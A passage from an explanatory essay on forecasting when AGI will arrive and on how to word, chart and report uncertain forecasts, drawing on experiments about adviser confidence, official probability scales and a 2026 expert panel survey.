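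Other choices depend on more than one deadline. A student who expects to work for forty years needs to know how likely AI is to have changed her profession by each of several dates, and a single median date would leave out most of that information.

Sarma and colleagues likewise think policymakers should ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They add that a bare probability can also be unhelpful, because it doesn't show whether a policy would change the outcome. They suggest deciding in advance what evidence would make a government reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Waiting for such a sign would make sense for the legislature only if it could set up the temporary scheme quickly enough afterwards.

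### Whether people prefer confident forecasters

A precise date may also appeal because it makes the speaker sound well informed. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one fairly well calibrated and one overconfident, who had estimated how likely various shares were to rise. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

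In the second and third experiments, the students took confidence as a sign of knowledge. In the third, they also believed that the more confident adviser had been right more often. This is a mistake, because two advisers who say 95% and 70% about the same shares will be right equally often. Price and Stone call judging advisers by their confidence the "confidence heuristic".

People's preference for confident speakers can reverse when they see one make a mistake. In two experiments, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In a scenario described by the British Psychological Society, participants at first believed the confident one of two witnesses to a car accident more. After learning that both had been wrong about what they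 were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney then ran two more experiments on opposing witnesses and concluded that people look for calibration rather than confidence or accuracy alone. A calibrated witness is sure only when there is good reason to be. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found much the same with advisers in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Confidence helped advisers who turned out to be accurate, but those who were confident and inaccurate had little credibility.

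None of this shows that people dislike uncertain forecasts. Earlier studies often confused advisers who sound unsure of themselves with advisers who state firmly that the outcome is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked when a confident adviser used it.

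This evidence suggests that an AI forecaster would lose credibility by saying "I don't really know, maybe 2035", but not necessarily by saying "there's an 80% chance that it will come between 2028 and 2075". The second answer is just as uncertain, but the forecaster sounds as if she knows how uncertain she should be.

People also act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of upcoming sports matches. Participants then saw a prediction from a statistical model or a human adviser, and in most of the studies they chose whether that prediction or their own would determine their bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in an American football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a combined score between 30 and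 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range followed the advice more often, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

One possible reason is that a range lets people check their own guess. Someone who had predicted 70 points would learn from the range that the adviser thought this unlikely, which a best guess of 45 alone wouldn't show.

However, sports fans know that matches are unpredictable, and Gaertig and Simmons gave them ranges of a reasonable size based on past results. A 47-year interval for an AI milestone might seem evasive to the same people. Audiences also differ. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could gain by lowering their average confidence, as long as they were clearly more confident about some questions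 than others.

The evidence that the public insists on certainty is weaker than many forecasters seem to think. People like confident speakers, but a speaker can sound confident while giving a range of dates.

### Why a wrong AI date costs so little

The experiments on witnesses and advisers suggest that confident forecasters should lose credibility when they are wrong, but only if people find out. Sah and colleagues found that when feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, participants went back to trusting confidence.

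A simple calculation shows why this matters for AI. Let *G* be what a speaker gains in attention from naming a confident date, and *D* the damage to her reputation if the audience concludes that she was wrong. Let *w* be the chance that the date is wrong, and *c* the chance that, if it is, the audience will find out and accept that she was wrong. Naming the date pays if

$$G > w \times c \times D$$

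Suppose that *G* is 10, *D* is 30 and *w* is 90%. If a television weather forecaster's viewers always notice her mistakes, *c* is 100%. Her expected loss is then 27, which is more than *G*, so the confident claim isn't worth making. If *c* is only 25%, the expected loss is 6.75, and the claim is worth making even though the speaker thinks it is 90% likely to be wrong. The speaker breaks even when *c* is about 37%.

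AI forecasters often risk little by naming a date that turns out to be wrong. If the date is a decade away, most of the audience will have forgotten the forecast by then. If they leave AGI undefined, as Elon Musk did, they can later argue that it arrived on time or that they meant something else. An earliest date, such as Dario Amodei's "as early as 2026", is even safer because it gives the audience a year to remember but can't be wrong just because that year passes. Even when the question is precise, experts may need years to agree on the result, as they may with the claimed Navier–Stokes proof.

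Distant dates are the safest for forecasters, who may have retired before those dates arrive. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Forecasters might favor that range because it is soon enough to interest an audience and too far off for anyone to check, but the data can't show their motives, and the predictions may have been sincere.

### What forecasters gain from precision

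Forecasters can give answers that are too narrow without meaning to mislead anyone. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster explain that listeners can reward an informative answer at once but can't reward an accurate one until the truth is known. They also showed how strong the habit of giving narrow answers is by asking three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group answered as if a friend had asked in conversation, while another had to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the right answer.

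The 95% ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time, and they were not significantly wider than the casual ones. The median person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. Widening a forecast of "2028 to 2040" that much would produce a range of about 200 years. If the errors had followed a bell curve, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough, so some of the answers must have been very far off.

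Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a hint about the likely size of the error. In their studies, the typical error, measured from the middle of the range, was usually between half the range's width and one and a half times its width. If someone without forecasting experience says "2028 to 2040", this rule implies an error of roughly 6 to 18 years from the midpoint, 2034, though nobody has tested the rule on AI dates.

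*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an online essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, defends such narrow answers as a sensible compromise. A dinner guest who wanted to be right 90% of the time would have to say "between 5 and 8" instead of "5:30ish", which is no use to the cook. One reader replied that nobody objects to narrow ranges in ordinary conversation, and that the problem is that people also give them when specifically asked for a 90% range. The reader is right about formal forecasts, where others will use the stated probability in their own calculations. The essay's defence works better for an expert who gives a journalist a quick guess, provided the journalist doesn't present it as more than that.

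Official forecasters sometimes avoid the problem by giving a range without a probability. Isengildina and Mattos note that the US Department of Agriculture does this for farm prices. From 1982 to 2002, its livestock ranges contained the actual price 48% of the time for broiler chickens, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. A farmer who assumed the price was almost certain to fall within the range would have been wrong more often than right.

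Some overconfidence is deliberate. Van Zant (2021) points out that giving advice is a social act, so advisers may say something different from what they privately believe. The economist Charles Manski calls the resulting claims "incredible certitude". He repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson, given a forecast as a range, told the economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), Manski criticises the US Congressional Budget Office for predicting the cost of new laws as a single number. In 2010, for example, it told Congress that a health-care reform would reduce the deficit by $138 billion over ten years.

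Manski objects that analysts get such numbers by making assumptions they can't defend. The same is true of a single date for AGI. To get one from a model like Cotra's, a forecaster has to choose one value for the computation that AGI requires, which nobody knows. Two forecasters who choose different values can then argue for 2030 and 2050 as if each date were a finding, a situation Manski calls "dueling certitudes".

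Competition between forecasters can make matters worse. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied this mathematically in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006). If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, forecasters gain by moving away from what everyone else says. Suppose ten people are predicting the arrival of AGI, and whoever names the right period gets all the fame, or shares it equally with the others who named it. Nine have already said "the 2030s". The tenth believes the following:

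| Period | Her probability | Number who would share the fame if she chose it | Her expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| The 2030s | 45% | 10 | 4.5% |
| The 2040s | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 2050 or later | 20% | 1 | 20% |

The forecaster thinks the 2030s are the most likely period, but that answer would give her the smallest expected share of the reward. Even "before 2030", which she gives a one in ten chance, would more than double her expected share. This kind of reward encourages unusual forecasts, whether early or late.

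Ottaviani and Sørensen also analysed forecasters who want clients to think them well informed. If clients take every forecast at face value, these forecasters stay closer to the consensus than their honest views would put them, because an unusual forecast is more likely to look foolish. An AI commentator competing for attention is more like a contestant, while a government adviser may be more like a forecaster protecting a reputation. We therefore can't use the model to predict in which direction AI forecasts as a whole will err. But it is a reason to value surveys such as AI Impacts', whose respondents gain nothing by standing out.

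### Companies and campaigners

The head of an AI company has a financial reason to name an early date. Suppose investors believe that their stake will be worth $100 billion when the company builds AGI and nothing otherwise, and they want a return of 15% a year. At the end of 2026, their stake would be worth

$$\frac{100}{1.15^{4}} \approx 57 \text{ billion dollars} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{100}{1.15^{14}} \approx 14 \text{ billion dollars}$$

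if they expect AGI at the end of 2030 or 2040 respectively. Persuading them that it will come ten years sooner makes the stake four times as valuable. Real AI companies also earn money from existing products, so the effect on their value would be smaller. Early dates have a cost as well, since a legislature that believes them may decide to regulate the company.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters had underestimated progress by a much larger margin. Leaders know about models that outsiders haven't seen. They may also be sincere, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to start an AI company.

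Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but they also treat investment as useful evidence because companies that invest have something to lose. A company's spending is probably better evidence of its beliefs than what its leader says on stage. But building a data centre doesn't commit a company to a date for AGI, since the company could also make money by using it to run today's products for more customers.

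Campaigners have similar motives. Early dates help those who want strict AI laws, because legislators tend to put off distant problems, while late dates help opponents by making such laws look premature. Each side can emphasize the timing that suits it without lying or even disagreeing with the other. If both think there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, one can warn that it could come within four years and the other can say that it probably won't.

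There is also a good reason to concentrate on early dates. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or a large terrorist attack, events that governments plan for even if they think them unlikely. A planner who expects AGI in 2045 should still consider what would happen if it came in 2030, because that would leave less time to prepare. The public can easily mistake such a scenario for a forecast, especially if its title includes a year, as *AI 2027* does.

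### The earliest of twenty dates

Even if every forecaster is honest, the public can get a misleading date because journalists choose whom to quote. Suppose twenty forecasters each name a year for AGI. Their dates follow a bell curve centred on 2045, with a standard deviation of eight years. For twenty draws from a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the centre, so the expected earliest date is

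$$2045 - 1.87 \times 8 \approx 2030$$

A journalist who wants a striking headline will quote that forecaster. "Expert predicts AGI by 2030" would be true, although the typical expert in the group expects it 15 years later. A journalist who wants a sceptical story could quote the latest date, about 2060.

| Number of forecasters | Expected earliest date | Expected latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | 2045 |
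| 5 | 2036 | 2054 |
| 20 | 2030 | 2060 |
| 50 | 2027 | 2063 |

The earliest date also depends on how many people make forecasts. If the number rises from five to fifty because AI has become a popular subject, the earliest date moves nine years closer, and readers may think experts have changed their minds. Real forecasts have a lopsided distribution, so the numbers would differ, but a larger group would still tend to produce more extreme dates.

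After a failed prediction, journalists can move on to the next forecaster. In the group of twenty, the second-earliest date is expected to be around 2034 and the third around 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, journalists will report that it is three years away, and in 2035 they will report that it is one year away. The public would hear a series of failed predictions from a group whose typical member had said 2045 all along.

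When AGI arrives, somebody will probably have predicted nearly the right year. With twenty predicted dates spread over about thirty years, one can be close without special insight, so a journalist who interviews that forecaster should ask what else they predicted.

There is little evidence of how journalists treat real AI dates, but Adamczewski checked articles about the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Most gave no result for either milestone, so their writers did not seem to think readers needed a date. Nearly all the rest gave only the result for HLMI, the earlier of the two. This fits a preference for early dates, but the survey paper's summary gives HLMI first, so the journalists may just have used the first figure they came to.

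## Ways to word and draw an uncertain forecast

A forecaster who gives a range of dates instead of a single year still has to explain it to people who may read only one sentence or glance at one chart. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have faced the same problem for decades. Psychologists have tested some of their solutions and found that readers often misunderstand even carefully defined words.

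### What readers understand by "likely"

In March 1951, US intelligence officials warned the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

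Kent and a colleague drew up a table matching phrases to odds. They began with 11 phrases but cut them to five, because intelligence evidence could rarely justify such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought fixed definitions gave ordinary language a false precision. They also pointed out, and Kent admitted, that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. His table never became compulsory. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey in which people generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a good deal about other terms.

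Similar scales are now official policy in two large organisations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

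| Term | Kent's table | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (Kent: "almost certain") | 87–99% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely, or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely (Kent: "almost certainly not") | 2–12% | 5–20% | 0–10% |

US intelligence analysts call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while the IPCC calls it "unlikely". Anyone who uses these words about AI should therefore say which scale they are using.

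A definition also helps only if readers apply it. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw no definitions, and some could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range next to each probability term in the sentence. The table below shows the median answers, with the first two groups combined.

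| Term | IPCC definition | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, readers' median answer for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's maximum for that term and the same as their median answer for "unlikely". A quarter of these readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Letting readers open the table made only a small difference. Putting the numbers in the sentence reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

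The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of them so that each term would appear equally often, and three of the rewritten sentences contained double negatives, such as a statement that storms are unlikely not to become more intense. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain the whole result.

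Later, larger studies also support putting numbers next to the words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and including numbers in the sentence helped. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes a test of the US intelligence scale with 924 participants. On average, 66% of interpretations matched the scale when the range appeared in brackets after the term, compared with 32% when readers saw no definitions.

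Budescu would also change the definitions, because the public uses "very likely" and "very unlikely" more loosely than the IPCC does. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from American respondents' everyday usage and tested them on Australian and British respondents. The new ranges matched about 40% of interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

Two expressions for the same low probability can also leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought a forecast had less scientific agreement and weaker evidence behind it when it called an outcome "unlikely" than when it gave the outcome "a small probability". If AI forecasts work the same way, "AGI is unlikely by 2030" will sound like a dismissal and "there is a small chance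 of AGI by 2030" like a warning. Kent had also noticed that readers who see the word "improbable" may stop worrying about an important outcome, even though a 30% chance of it deserves attention.

*Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (Hullman, 2019) reviews research finding that experts tend to prefer words to express uncertainty, while the people who use their forecasts tend to prefer numbers. Experts often fear that a number will mislead people or look too precise. A range such as "30–50%" addresses the worry about precision better than "quite possible" does, because it shows how imprecise the forecast is.

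### Probability and confidence in the evidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a forecaster may also give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date because she has two models and can't choose between them. One model puts the chance at 90% and the other at 10%. If a new test result is three times as likely under the optimistic model, her weight on that model rises from 50% to 75%, and her forecast becomes

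$$0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 70\%$$

A single result has moved her forecast by 20 percentage points, so her 50% is less stable than the 50% chance of heads on a coin known to be fair, which one toss wouldn't change. People who are about to act on her forecast need to know how easily it could change.

The IPCC uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood terms describe how probable an outcome is. Confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", describe how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to interpret confidence as a probability. "High confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance, and an author can have high confidence that something is very unlikely. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) explains that one aim of the 2010 guidance was to make the difference between the scales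 clearer.

US intelligence assessments that put likelihood and confidence in one sentence also confused senior officials, according to the National Intelligence University. If an analyst writes "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely", a reader may blend the two terms into one weaker probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence.

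The IPCC's rules also cover cases in which authors shouldn't give a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to say so. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean "we don't know". They may publish a probability distribution based on a formal survey of experts only if they have high confidence in it.

Forecasts of AGI dates would probably fail that last test, since experts disagree by decades and nobody has a record of getting such a date right. But a survey organiser can be highly confident of what the experts answered, so "experts give a 40% chance" is much better supported than "there is a 40% chance".

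### One survey answer as a headline, a sentence and a paragraph

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, about AGI in two steps. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does.

The Institute defined AGI as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their peers. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

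The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. The Institute's heading for these results leaves out the "if" and gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI. But a reader who wants the chance of AGI by 2050 has to allow for the possibility that it doesn't come this century:

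$$P(\text{by year } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by year } t \text{, if before 2100})$$

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the column's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Leaving out the condition makes the forecast date look about seven years too early.

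These figures are approximate, mainly because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and a different expert may be in the middle each time. An example with three invented panellists shows how much this can matter.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Eli | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Farah | 95% | 70% | 67% |
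| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own overall chances is only 25%. The Institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median. The 2057 date also assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. As with LEAP's question about rapid progress, the panellists were forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. A majority might not recognise AGI until some years after it arrives, or might declare it too early.

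The definitions of AGI also differ. A footnote in the Institute's post defines it as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile, and it has no cost limit. A journalist should check the survey question before copying either version.

With those cautions, a newspaper could use this headline:

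> AI experts on forecasting panel, asked in spring 2026, see 40% chance of AI beating top professionals at desk jobs by 2050

A reporter with room for a full sentence could add more dates and explain that the experts were forecasting a vote:

> The LEAP forecasting panel surveyed its AI experts in April and May 2026. Their answers imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 that most of the panel will agree that an AI product outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

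A paragraph has room for the whole definition and the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century:

> In April and May 2026 the LEAP panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means an AI product that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do them better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Combined with the experts' dates, this implies a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds around 2057. The other 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. These figures summarise opinions, and nobody yet has a record of predicting AGI correctly.

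The headline gives a probability for 2050 instead of saying "AGI by 2057" because a year on its own looks like a fixed date. The headline can still mislead. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest giving both. An editor could add that the same answers imply a 60% chance that AI won't reach this level by 2050.

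None of the three versions uses a word such as "likely". The 40% chance by 2050 is "unlikely" and the 60% chance by 2065 is "likely" on the US intelligence scale, but both are "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Two reporters using different official scales could therefore publish stories that seem to contradict each other.

### Why charts leave uncertainty out

Hullman, a computer scientist who studies data visualisation, examined 612 charts that news outlets, statistical agencies and research organisations published online in February 2019. Readers were meant to draw wider conclusions from the data in 449 of them, but only 14 of those (3%) showed any uncertainty.

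She then surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers. About three-quarters of those surveyed had shown uncertainty at least once in the past year, but more than a third did so in no more than a tenth of their charts. Nearly half had planned or tried to show it in a chart and then left it out. Hullman reports these reasons:

| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Share of 85 answers |
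|---|---|
| Not wanting to confuse or overwhelm viewers | 62% |
| No access to the information | 47% |
| Not knowing how to calculate it | 26% |
| Not wanting the data to seem questionable | 17% |

Hullman recruited these chart-makers on Twitter and thinks that people interested in uncertainty were probably more willing to take part. Chart-makers in general may therefore leave uncertainty out even more often. She found that many of those she recruited value uncertainty in principle but see a chart as a way to send a clear signal, which they think showing uncertainty would make less clear.

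Organisers of AI surveys can't do much to change that attitude, but they can remove two of the practical obstacles. If they publish the 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% dates as well as the median, a newspaper's graphics team won't have to find or calculate them.

Some of Hullman's interviewees preferred to make a chart deliberately imprecise. One designer sorted rough estimates into broad bands because exact points on an axis would have implied precision that he didn't have. An AI chart could do the same by showing "the 2040s" instead of 2047, but readers still couldn't see how probable each decade is.

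### Fans, curves and dots

The fan chart is a common way of drawing an uncertain forecast. Past values form a single line, and shaded bands spread out from its end to show where future values may fall. It suits quantities that people measure repeatedly, such as benchmark scores or revenue. For the forecaster who gave equal weight to METR's three doubling times, the line would end at the 320 minutes measured in November 2025. Her 80% band would then widen to cover 14 to 125 hours a year later, with the median at 39 hours. (The hours would need a logarithmic scale, or the lower half of the band would be too thin to see.)

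A band's label matters as much as its shape. The narrow bands in AI Impacts' charts are easy to mistake for the range of expert opinion. A chart-maker should write "80% chance of falling in this band" on the band itself, because people may copy the chart without its caption.

A cumulative curve suits a forecast of AGI's arrival better than a fan chart, because the date itself is uncertain and AGI may never arrive. The curve shows the chance that AGI has arrived by each year. For the LEAP experts, it would pass through 20% in 2039, 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065, and end at 80% in 2099. The gap between the end of the curve and 100% is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

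The same forecast can be drawn as a quantile dotplot, which turns the probability into a small number of equally likely outcomes. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance:

| By 2039 | 2040–2050 | 2051–2065 | 2066–2099 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ●●●● | ●●●● | ●●●● | ●●●● | ●●●● |

A reader who wants the chance by 2050 can count eight dots out of 20, which is 40%. The dots to the right of 2050 are just as visible, so it is hard to mistake 2050 for a prediction. (A proper dotplot would spread the dots along a time axis, but that would require more dates than the Institute's post gives.)

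In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested whether pictures of uncertainty help people make better decisions. Participants decided when to catch a bus and were paid according to how well they chose. Those who saw a dotplot with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than those shown no information about uncertainty. Cumulative curves did nearly as well. Both displays worked better than written probabilities, whose usefulness depended on which probability the text gave.

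This is good evidence for showing a whole distribution to people who have a decision to make. It is weaker evidence about AGI charts, because people catch buses every day and soon find out whether they left too late. A clear picture can also make a poor forecast more persuasive, so the chart, like the headline, needs to state the definition, the group surveyed and the date of the survey.

### Whether to give a number at all

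Kent thought that analysts often choose vague words to avoid responsibility. He listed expressions such as "apparently" and "reportedly", which let a writer suggest something without committing to it. Vague words also make a forecaster impossible to score. If she says there is "a serious possibility" of AGI by the end of 2030 and it doesn't arrive, she can claim that she meant 20%, for a Brier penalty of 0.04. If she meant 80%, as one of Kent's colleagues did by the same phrase in 1951, the penalty should be 0.64. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid hard judgements just to lower the risk of being wrong, and to be clear enough for others to check their accuracy.

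However, Kent accepted that analysts can't give odds for some events. For these he wanted them to write "possible" with no adjective, to signal that the event was worth planning for although nobody could say how probable it was. He forbade "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" because they imply odds without stating them.

He also described how hard it was to refuse to give a number. Officials who asked for an impossible estimate would threaten to get one from people who knew less. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The analysts printed a warning in red across the tables, in case somebody separated them from the text that explained their assumptions. Dates in AI forecasts could use a similar warning, since the Institute's own heading gave the LEAP experts' 2050 date without the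 condition attached to it.

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory or on her own judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so only judgement is left. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that her judgement is reliable here, and stating her guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

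This argument hardly applies to next year's benchmark scores, for which there are past data and forecasters with track records. It applies much more to AGI dates, though forecasters can at least use trends in computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about extinction, and their essay isn't a reason to stop publishing forecasts of the next FrontierMath score.

One reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If the legislature in the earlier example spends $40 million to prevent $200 million of damage without discussing the odds, it is still acting as if the chance of the AI milestone before 2032 is above 20%, and nobody can question that figure because nobody has stated it. But this reply doesn't make the forecasts more reliable. The three forecasters in that example put the chance at 38%, 5% and 25%, and a legislature with no way to choose among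 them may want a plan that works for all three.

### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend plans of this kind in their RAND review. They would use forecasts to choose scenarios that are plausible, would have large effects and lack adequate preparation. Governments would reconsider their plans when an agreed trigger occurs, such as AI systems largely automating more than 50% of AI research. They would also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it depends on. Safety rules should follow what AI systems can do, for example, while support for workers can follow changes in the job market. (Language models largely drafted the review, but the survey dates in its summary match those that Grace and colleagues published.)

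A trigger can reduce the need for an exact probability. Suppose that the legislature can spend $6 million now on preparing the temporary scheme, and pay the other $40 million only if a trigger shows that the milestone is close. If the trigger always comes in time and there are no false alarms, preparing is worthwhile when

$$p \times (200 - 40) > 6, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 3.75\%$$

All three forecasters would now recommend preparing, though they still disagree about the odds. But if the trigger gives enough warning only half the time, preparing is worthwhile only if *p* is above 7.5%. In that case, the forecaster who says 5% will advise against preparing, and the one who says 38% will advise buying the full scheme at once. The legislature therefore still needs a rough probability and an estimate of how reliable the trigger is.

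A trigger also needs rules as precise as those for a forecasting question. A trigger set at "half of all code" would already have been reached at Anthropic but not, by the available measures, in the wider software industry. The 50% trigger for AI research would have the same problem unless its rules specified whose research counts, how to measure automation and who decides whether the trigger has been reached.

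ODNI asks analysts to name, in every major assessment, indicators that would change their judgement if observed. An AI forecaster could do this in one sentence, for example, by saying she would move her median date earlier if AI systems began to complete month-long projects without help. Readers would then know what to watch for, even if they didn't trust her date.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses scenarios to describe how AI might develop by 2030. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow down or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. It gives reasons for each scenario. For example, shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up.

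"Plausible" works here much like Kent's "possible" without an adjective. It gives governments a reason to prepare for all three outcomes without implying that anyone knows the odds. The reasons also suggest what to monitor. But almost any rate of progress would fit one of the scenarios, so nobody will be able to score the statement in 2030. A minister also can't tell whether the experts think a slowdown has a 5% or a 50% chance, which matters if she can prepare properly for only one outcome.

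The writers could keep the scenarios and publish the range of probabilities that individual contributors give each one, along with a separate judgement of how good the evidence is. They would first have to define "slow" and "dramatic" in measurable terms. Otherwise, contributors could disagree about what the words mean as widely as Kent's board did in 1951.

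## Keeping trust when a forecast is uncertain or changes

Forecasters often fear that people will stop believing them if they admit how uncertain they are or change their minds. Psychologists have tested the first fear more thoroughly than the second, mostly with statistics, weather forecasts and natural disasters.

### Numerical ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a vague warning that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat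 higher or lower. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| What participants saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made readers see the number as less certain, as it should, but didn't significantly reduce their trust. The vague warning reduced their trust in the number by one point. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague warning by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

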